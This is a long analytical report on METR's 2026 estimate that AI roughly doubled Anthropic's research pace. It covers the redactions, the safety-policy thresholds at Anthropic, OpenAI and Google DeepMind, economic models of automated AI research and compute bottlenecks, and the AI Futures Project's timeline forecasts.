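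The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Training a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark raises its score more than its general ability. If Anthropic's competitors do this more, their scores are a poor standard for judging Claude, and 1.9 is the better estimate of Anthropic's pace.

A third possible explanation, which would count against METR's result, is that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, inflating its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, raised this possibility. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations because they don't know in detail how each company trains its models.

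METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. It also notes that the benchmarks in the index are becoming saturated, so the estimate increasingly depends on the few that models still find hard.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

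METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause. That leaves AI, hiring and other changes in how the company works. According to dprkay, METR quotes eleven researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher's preferred explanation appears in the published version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

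METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause during 2026. As an example of how AI helped, one researcher said in an interview that testing a single idea used to take a day or two of coding, so people left some untested, and that with AI they try far more of them.

Anthropic's staff used emoji to vote in informal Slack polls on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. The median answer in Anthropic's March survey was a factor of four. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since voters can see their colleagues' votes and may be the keenest users.

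The 80% refers to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then the pace without AI would be about 1.2. This calculation treats the effects of AI and other causes as separate, but in practice they interact. A new researcher who joins a company full of capable agents gets more done than the same person would have in 2024, and it is hard to say whether to attribute the gain to hiring or to AI.

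#### What outsiders can't check

A reader cannot tell from this arithmetic why METR chose 80% rather than 50%. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and has not seen the private version, says that Anthropic redacted the reasons. METR's table of what it could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress might have helped most, because they could show whether Anthropic was finding better methods faster without relying on benchmarks.

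Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish conceded the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument from someone who fears a race, because publishing methods for faster research would speed everyone up, but it is less reassuring because the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests.

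Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not have settled the question either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Readers also have to trust that METR judged independently. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised the redactions anyway, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

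### A decisive finding or a fragile one

Cotra considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, mainly because AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists the assessment's weaknesses but still finds the central result significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the bottleneck finding too.

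METR's conclusion didn't surprise Mowshowitz, but he was surprised that it surprised others. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the report it published with Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. If so, METR's conclusion went against its own expectations, so it is less likely to have come from a wishful reading of ambiguous evidence.

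dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways to see which patterns fit the data. A sudden jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. So does a jump followed ten weeks later by a slope 1.69 times the old one. The error bars are large enough that the whole pattern might be noise. dprkay also suspects that indices like this one tend to produce straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do.

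Even so, dprkay's favoured hypothesis, that the pace was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and rose to about 2 only recently, is close to METR's. They disagree mainly about when Anthropic sped up and by how much. This matters to forecasters because a pace that is still rising suggests a feedback loop, while a single step up to a steady pace could have many causes.

The objection about well-specified tasks is harder to answer with a new trend line. METR says the link between its benchmark scores and broader real-world capability is uncertain. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast at tasks with gradable answers but no faster at choosing what to research, the AECI would show the pace doubling even though progress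 on the skill most likely to hold back full automation hadn't sped up.

But Paleka argues that faster progress on gradable tasks can be enough to speed up researchers. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks that "could go either way", because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress and many better algorithms may emerge only with ever larger training runs.

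METR's result is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's pace has increased on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks cover. The estimated factor of two is much less certain, because it rests on an index that is also consistent with a factor of 1.1 and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold.

### From a measurement to a trigger

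Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The threshold is met if progress has reached that rate, or is expected to, and automated research is a plausible cause.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

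METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, or from 1.7, but a reader of the public version would have thought the acceleration was clearly below two.

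The two comparisons are also easy to confuse. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as comparing the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while the policy compares progress with an earlier period. On the rough figures above, Anthropic's pace would be 1.9 times the old one but only 1.6 times what it would be without AI, because hiring and other changes would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace anyway. A company could therefore honestly say that AI had not doubled its speed when it was very near a threshold based on past progress.

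METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, and Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic's more cautious wording is defensible, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR used the average over nineteen months when progress may have been slow. Suppose the average was 15 points a year, but Anthropic's best sustained stretch was 18. The threshold would be 36 points a year, and the current 29 would fall well short. An outsider could settle such a dispute only if the policy specified how long a rate must last to count as sustained and which index to measure it with.

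#### What Anthropic did in November

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had begun to do so by delaying pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects including alignment.

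Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait directly slows the feedback loop, but only slightly. If a company finished a new internal model every ten weeks, a two-week wait would lengthen each cycle by a fifth at most, and by less in practice because staff would keep using the previous model.

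The delay is also modest. At twice the old pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as three months used to, and research continues during the delay. It at least shows that a leading company can postpone a major training run before anything has gone wrong. The larger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is for laws that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

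### How other companies draw the line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

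The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. It does not quantify "substantially".

A company moving at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic would be well below OpenAI's fivefold mark for "Critical". It would arguably be past Google DeepMind's first level, depending on who decides what counts as substantial. OpenAI's "High" level could be reached earliest, since it depends on what a model can do for a researcher rather than on whether progress has sped up, but it is also the vaguest. OpenAI judged in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 fell short of "High", and by mid-August its agents were working about three eight-hour days for every day of human work. These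 may be consistent, but an outsider can't easily tell how much help would have been enough.

### Whether a doubled pace comes too late

Anthropic's threshold detects a doubled pace of progress, so it can't warn of one in advance. METR published its estimate thirteen months after the faster trend began, and even a permanent team inside the company would have needed several new models to be sure of the trend.

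A lower threshold would trigger sooner, but the measurement isn't precise enough to support one. The lower end of METR's interval is about four-fifths of its estimate. With the same proportions, an estimate of 1.3 would have an interval from about 1.0 to 1.9. The low end would be barely above 1, which means no acceleration, even before allowing for other assumptions about the scale. A company that stopped work at 1.3 might well be responding to measurement error.

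Crossing the factor-of-two threshold could still give early warning. Claude led only about a quarter of the measured work in August, and if AI's contribution keeps growing, Anthropic's pace could rise from a factor of two to four or more. Anthropic would then cross the threshold before most of the danger arrived, though nobody knows how long before. As progress speeds up, a company has less time to confirm each further doubling.

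The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects, which offers the best chance of early warning. Anthropic measures progress during training and forecasts how the next model will perform, so it doesn't have to wait for a finished model. Those forecasts could show a doubling months before any benchmark score does. METR saw some of them, but Anthropic redacted the details, so for now the public has to wait for the benchmark scores.

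## Models that link automated research labour to the pace of progress

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Forecasters and economists have built simple models to calculate how much more, and whether the speed-up could sustain itself. Small changes to the models' inputs can reverse the conclusion.

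### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

AI agents help a company find better algorithms but don't add any chips, so they speed up only part of the growth in effective compute. Suppose algorithms supply a share s of the growth, compute keeps growing as before, and algorithmic progress becomes m times as fast. Then

pace of progress = (1 − s) + s × m

For the pace to double, algorithmic progress must become m = 1 + 1/s times as fast, where s is the share of growth that algorithms supply. That is 3 times as fast if the share is half and 2.5 times as fast if it is two-thirds.

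The true share is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms make pre-training about three times as efficient each year. On those figures, algorithms supply about 42% of the growth and m is 3.4. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency across all stages of training rises tenfold a year, which would make the share about 60% and m 2.7.

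Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress speeds up less than they do. Cotra models this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If researchers work four times as fast with the same chips, progress only doubles. Speeding up progress by a factor of m therefore requires a labour uplift of m². Cotra takes m to be between 2 and 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, and gets an uplift of 4 to 9.

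The equal weights are an assumption. In a company that spends efficiently, an input's weight should match its share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight is a third, the required uplift is the cube of m, or 8 to 27.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. The uplift from AI then has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress the uplift must be about 10, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

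To estimate roughly how much higher, suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both normally triple each year, so that each new gain takes proportionally more effort. If algorithmic progress has run at twice its old rate for six months, researchers are half a year ahead of schedule and need about 1.7 times the usual effort to maintain that pace. If the supply of chips is no larger than planned, this takes 3 times the labour, so the required labour uplift rises from 4 to 12. If progress has run at three times its old rate for the same six months, the required uplift rises from 9 to 81.

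Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the average of about 12 in Anthropic's Slack polls. This is weak support, because the same method can produce 12 or 81 depending on a number that nobody outside the company knows. The required uplift would also be lower if AI did not cause all of the acceleration. If a fifth of the doubling came from hiring, and algorithms supply half of all growth, AI had to make algorithmic progress only 2.1 times as fast, which requires an initial uplift of 4.6 instead of 9.

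### How a shortage of chips caps the speed-up

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, remarks that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. They also had to wait for factories to produce enough uranium and plutonium. AI researchers similarly have to wait for their experiments to run.

The Cobb-Douglas function has no limit of this kind. With a million times as much labour and the same chips, it predicts a thousandfold speed-up, which is hard to believe. Economists can set a limit by using a more general function:

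algorithmic progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how well labour and compute substitute for each other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and lower when the inputs are poor substitutes. An elasticity of 0.5 describes a project that originally spends half its time on people's work and half waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, the project can go at most twice as fast, however quickly people work.

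The table shows how many times faster algorithmic progress becomes when the supply of experiment compute stays the same.

| Labour uplift | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 16 | 2 |

If the elasticity is 0.5 and algorithms supply half of all growth, even free and unlimited labour would raise the overall pace to only 1.5 times its original level. METR's finding is therefore evidence against a limit that tight, if AI caused most of the acceleration. It is only weak evidence about looser limits, because elasticities of 1 and 0.8 give almost the same result at an uplift of 4. At an uplift of 100, the results differ by nearly a factor of two. A company's research could therefore speed up smoothly for a year or more before the shortage of chips became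 obvious.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the function and got conflicting results. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. If small experiments are still informative, better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Extra labour helps much less if researchers have to test ideas at close to frontier scale, because the compute needed for each experiment then grows.

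Companies have some ways around the limit. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, as TasteVal measures. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fullest model but expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. But automated researchers also run on chips, so every agent a company adds takes some computing power away from experiments or training.

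A shortage of training compute could matter too. The formula for the pace treats algorithms and compute as separate contributions, but some algorithmic improvements help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a company that stopped scaling up its training runs would soon gain nothing from new algorithmic ideas.

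### When the acceleration sustains itself

For progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though the next one is harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from an intelligence explosion, which they define as capability becoming infinite in finite time.

The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

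- *The return to research* is the number of doublings in algorithmic efficiency that a company gets from each doubling of research effort. Effort here combines people, AI agents and experiment compute.
- *The effect of capability on research* is how much a better model raises that effort.
- *The effect of algorithms on capability* is how much better a model gets when algorithmic efficiency rises.

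If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself, and if it is below 1, the effect of each improvement dies away. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. At that return, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, so 4.5 points of extra capability have to double research effort for progress to keep up, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

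Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, so the actual gain per point is estimated at about 9%, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half, which gives the feedback loop a strength of 0.56.

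Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet, though they think the loop is getting stronger. That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table keeps their other numbers and varies only that rate, using estimates they cite.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
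|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. But the 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and because labour is only part of research effort. If labour and compute have equal weight, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles total effort. This reduces the 9% to about 4% a point, which makes the loop too weak to sustain itself even in the last row.

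A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.56, an improvement worth 100 units leads to another 56, then about 31, and so on, totalling nearly 230. If hiring and the supply of chips kept growing at their old rates, algorithmic progress would eventually settle at more than twice its old speed. Anthropic's doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to cause runaway growth.

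#### A threshold that capability scores can't show

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition differently. His "reproduction number" works like the one for an epidemic, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. He multiplies the gain in research productivity that a better model could bring by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder.

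Suppose a better model could make a company's research 10% more productive, but slow code review and failed experiments reduce the gain to 6%. If the next step is 8% harder, the reproduction number is 0.75 (6% divided by 8%) and the effect fades. If the company fixes its review process and raises the gain to 9%, the number rises to 1.125 and improvements begin to compound. No benchmark score would show this change, because the model is no more capable than before.

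Crossing the threshold may also be hard to notice at first. In Burtsev's model, the time a company takes to build and deploy a successor limits how fast improvements can compound. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small improvement would take more than three and a half years to double. With a reproduction number of 2, it could double every six months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the length of each cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs and experiments take time, which is a strong reason to doubt a literal explosion, though progress could still become far too fast for governments to follow.

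Measuring one company at a time could miss the threshold. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

### The case for diminishing returns

In most industries, ideas have become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

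Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that AI companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and that they may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. He estimates from the best current data that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

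Naam's figure looks far more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose central estimate would need to rise by less than a factor of two for the loop to sustain itself. The gap shrinks if AI has sped up only the labour part of research, because their loop would then have to be about 3.6 times stronger. Their other numbers give Naam's range only if AI raised total research effort by about 30% to 65% while models gained those 16 points. An increase of that size was a reasonable reading of the public evidence in September. METR's November assessment counts against Naam's further claim that there were no signs of acceleration, but a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

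There are more specific reasons to expect diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly picks the apples on the low branches, but people have to climb for the rest. Some gains also have a ceiling. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, an agent can at most double its speed. If two processes each account for half of training costs and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total by at most half.

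Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. This complicates early warning, because the start of a spurt would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration. A spurt could also be confined to skills that are easy to check, such as optimising code.

Other sceptics doubt that faster work will produce faster progress. *Lossy self-improvement* revives an argument of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. He also expects people to remain a bottleneck, because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task for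 AI.

### The replies

Diminishing returns alone don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, because the condition for it already accounts for them. In agriculture and semiconductors, better products did little to increase the number of researchers, but if AI does the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. The feedback is weak today partly because AI does only some of the research, so it should get stronger as AI does more.

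The limits on particular kinds of improvement may also be temporary. In Burtsev's model, progress gets steadily harder as researchers exhaust one approach to AI, which eventually ends any self-amplifying period. A new architecture would make more improvement possible. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI built to score well on benchmarks might discover a much more efficient way of learning, which would improve its broader abilities. Nobody can predict such a discovery from past trends, so it is a reason for uncertainty more than an argument for an explosion.

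In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list several ways in which an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

### Measurements that could decide between these views

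AI companies could provide most of the missing numbers. The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency since 2024, measured at several model sizes. The earlier table shows that the difference between a threefold and a tenfold yearly gain reverses the conclusion. A few models can't establish this rate, because companies may release several years of ideas at once. When METR reported a jump in pre-training progress at OpenAI in November, gw (2026) replied in *gw's Shortform* that the company had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and might have applied its stored-up research and unused compute together.

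Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. It also suggests that a shortage of experiment compute had not yet made extra labour worthless at OpenAI, though the share may have started out tiny.

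Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how well labour and compute substitute for each other by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change to distinguish between elasticities. With twice the labour, progress would be 1.41 times as fast if the elasticity is 1 and 1.33 times as fast if it is 0.5, and no manager could reliably tell these apart. With ten times the labour, progress would be 3.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. A company could test substitution directly by giving some teams far more agents but no extra chips.

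The most useful measurement would be how much each new model adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial of the productivity gain from greater capability. A company could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others. Nobody would have to work without AI, so this would avoid the main problem with METR's trials. If the newer model scored five points higher on the ECI, a gain of 15% per point would roughly double research effort, while a gain of 9% would multiply it by about 1.5. The company would have to measure the effect on whole projects, including time spent waiting for chips, because the gain in coding speed alone would overstate the strength of the loop. By repeating the trial with each generation of models, the company could see whether the loop's strength was approaching 1 before this showed in the pace of progress.

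## Forecasts of the date, and how they fared in 2026

To turn measurements into a date, a forecaster has to estimate where AI stands today, how fast it is improving and what level it must reach. The required level is largely a guess, because nobody has yet built a system that reaches it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes the most detailed forecasts of this kind and revised them three times in 2026.

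### A date from three numbers

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set out what they consider the best simple model. It predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their measure is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes the engineers' coding. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remaining gain doubles at a steady rate:

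months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20, and a gain (the uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
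|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.5 | 5.2 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | 4.2 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Target is 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Target is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

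Doubling the target, the most speculative input, delays the forecast date by only about five months. The date depends heavily on today's uplift if that uplift is close to 1. METR's second trial of developers found an uplift of 1.04 for one group and 1.2 for the other, and switching between those figures moves the date by almost a year.

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because the trial had missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. The high figure was 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff in the spring. To estimate the doubling time, the AI Futures Project compared that survey with one from seven months earlier, in which the median answer was 1.25. The gain over 1 had risen from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again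 to five, partly in deference to colleagues.

If staff always exaggerate their gain by the same factor, the error cancels out and the doubling time is still right. But the earlier survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code, and the two figures are different kinds of average, so the doubling time is a rough estimate.

### The full model

The group's full model has 33 parameters and simulates the feedback loop. At each level of capability, AI can do some share of the coding at an AI company. AI and human coders use experiment compute to run experiments, and research taste determines how much progress each experiment brings. This progress raises effective compute, which makes the next models better at both coding and choosing experiments.

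The model has two milestones after the Automated Coder. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model originally used METR's time horizon to set how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The forecasters guessed what horizon would be enough, and the model calculated the effective compute needed to reach it. The AI Futures Project now says this method has "huge weaknesses", one of which is that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon. In August it added two alternatives. One uses coding uplift, much as the simple model does, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI.

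All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method and all the dates depend on the same assumptions about how quickly effective compute will grow. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

Research taste matters most once coding is automated, when choosing better experiments is the main way left to speed up research. The model has one parameter for how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and another for how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's. In August, Eli Lifland raised the first from 2.1 to 2.3 and the second from 3.7 to 4, after seeing early results from a test of research taste by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo had already set the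 first parameter at 3, so he expected faster progress from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland, who had worked on the same model and seen the same evidence, put his 90% date at October 2070. Lifland allowed more for a shortage of training data and for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

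### A simpler model, and a parameter worth 21 years

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa objects that one parameter in the full model could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less time than the last. Suppose ten more doublings are needed and the next takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the wait is 40 months. If each takes 10% longer than the last, the wait is 64 months, and if each takes 10% less time, it is 26 months. In the last case, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. One reason to expect some shortening is that a person who can manage a one-month project can often manage a two-month one. But the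 data don't show how much to expect, and forecasters disagree strongly about it.

Kwa's own model, from February 2026, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It calculates f, the share of AI research that AI can automate. By Amdahl's law, research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so automating 99% of it makes it 100 times as fast.

The share of work that AI can automate rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. In the middle of Kwa's range, raising the share from 50% to 73% takes about a 20-fold increase in effective compute. Each 20-fold increase multiplies the ratio of automated to unautomated work by about 2.7. If AI could automate a third of the work in January 2026, a ratio of 1 to 2, reaching 99%, or 99 to 1, would take 5.3 such increases. With algorithms improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so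 each 20-fold increase takes about 14 months. AI would then reach 99% in a little over six years, in early 2032.

This calculation leaves out feedback from automation, which speeds up progress, as well as diminishing returns and slower growth in chip supply after 2029, which slow it down. The full simulation includes all three and also has a median in 2032.

To be cautious, Kwa assumed that AI never automates quite all of the work, and he left out research taste as a separate factor that could push progress further. He spent only about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses, so it is mainly useful as a check on the larger one. Even with cautious assumptions and a quarter as many parameters, it predicts enormous changes within a decade. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately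 slow it.

His model and competing ones can't be tested on data from before 2025, because AI did so little AI research then. That is why the events of 2026 are so valuable for testing them.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of eight experts with experience of AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

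METR also asked both groups how certain results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%. The experts' median would rise only slightly, to 20.5%, perhaps because many of them already expected AI to manage such projects. Beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would change neither group's forecast much, since both expected models to saturate the benchmark by 2027. Claude Opus 4.6's results in 2026 showed they were right.

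If a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts' estimate would have risen above 50%, but some superforecasters would still have been doubtful. None of the medians deserves much weight, because there were only 18 participants and their estimates sometimes differed by a factor of a thousand or more. It is more useful that the two groups mostly agreed on what evidence would bring them closer together, though a test of month-long, open-ended projects is still missing.

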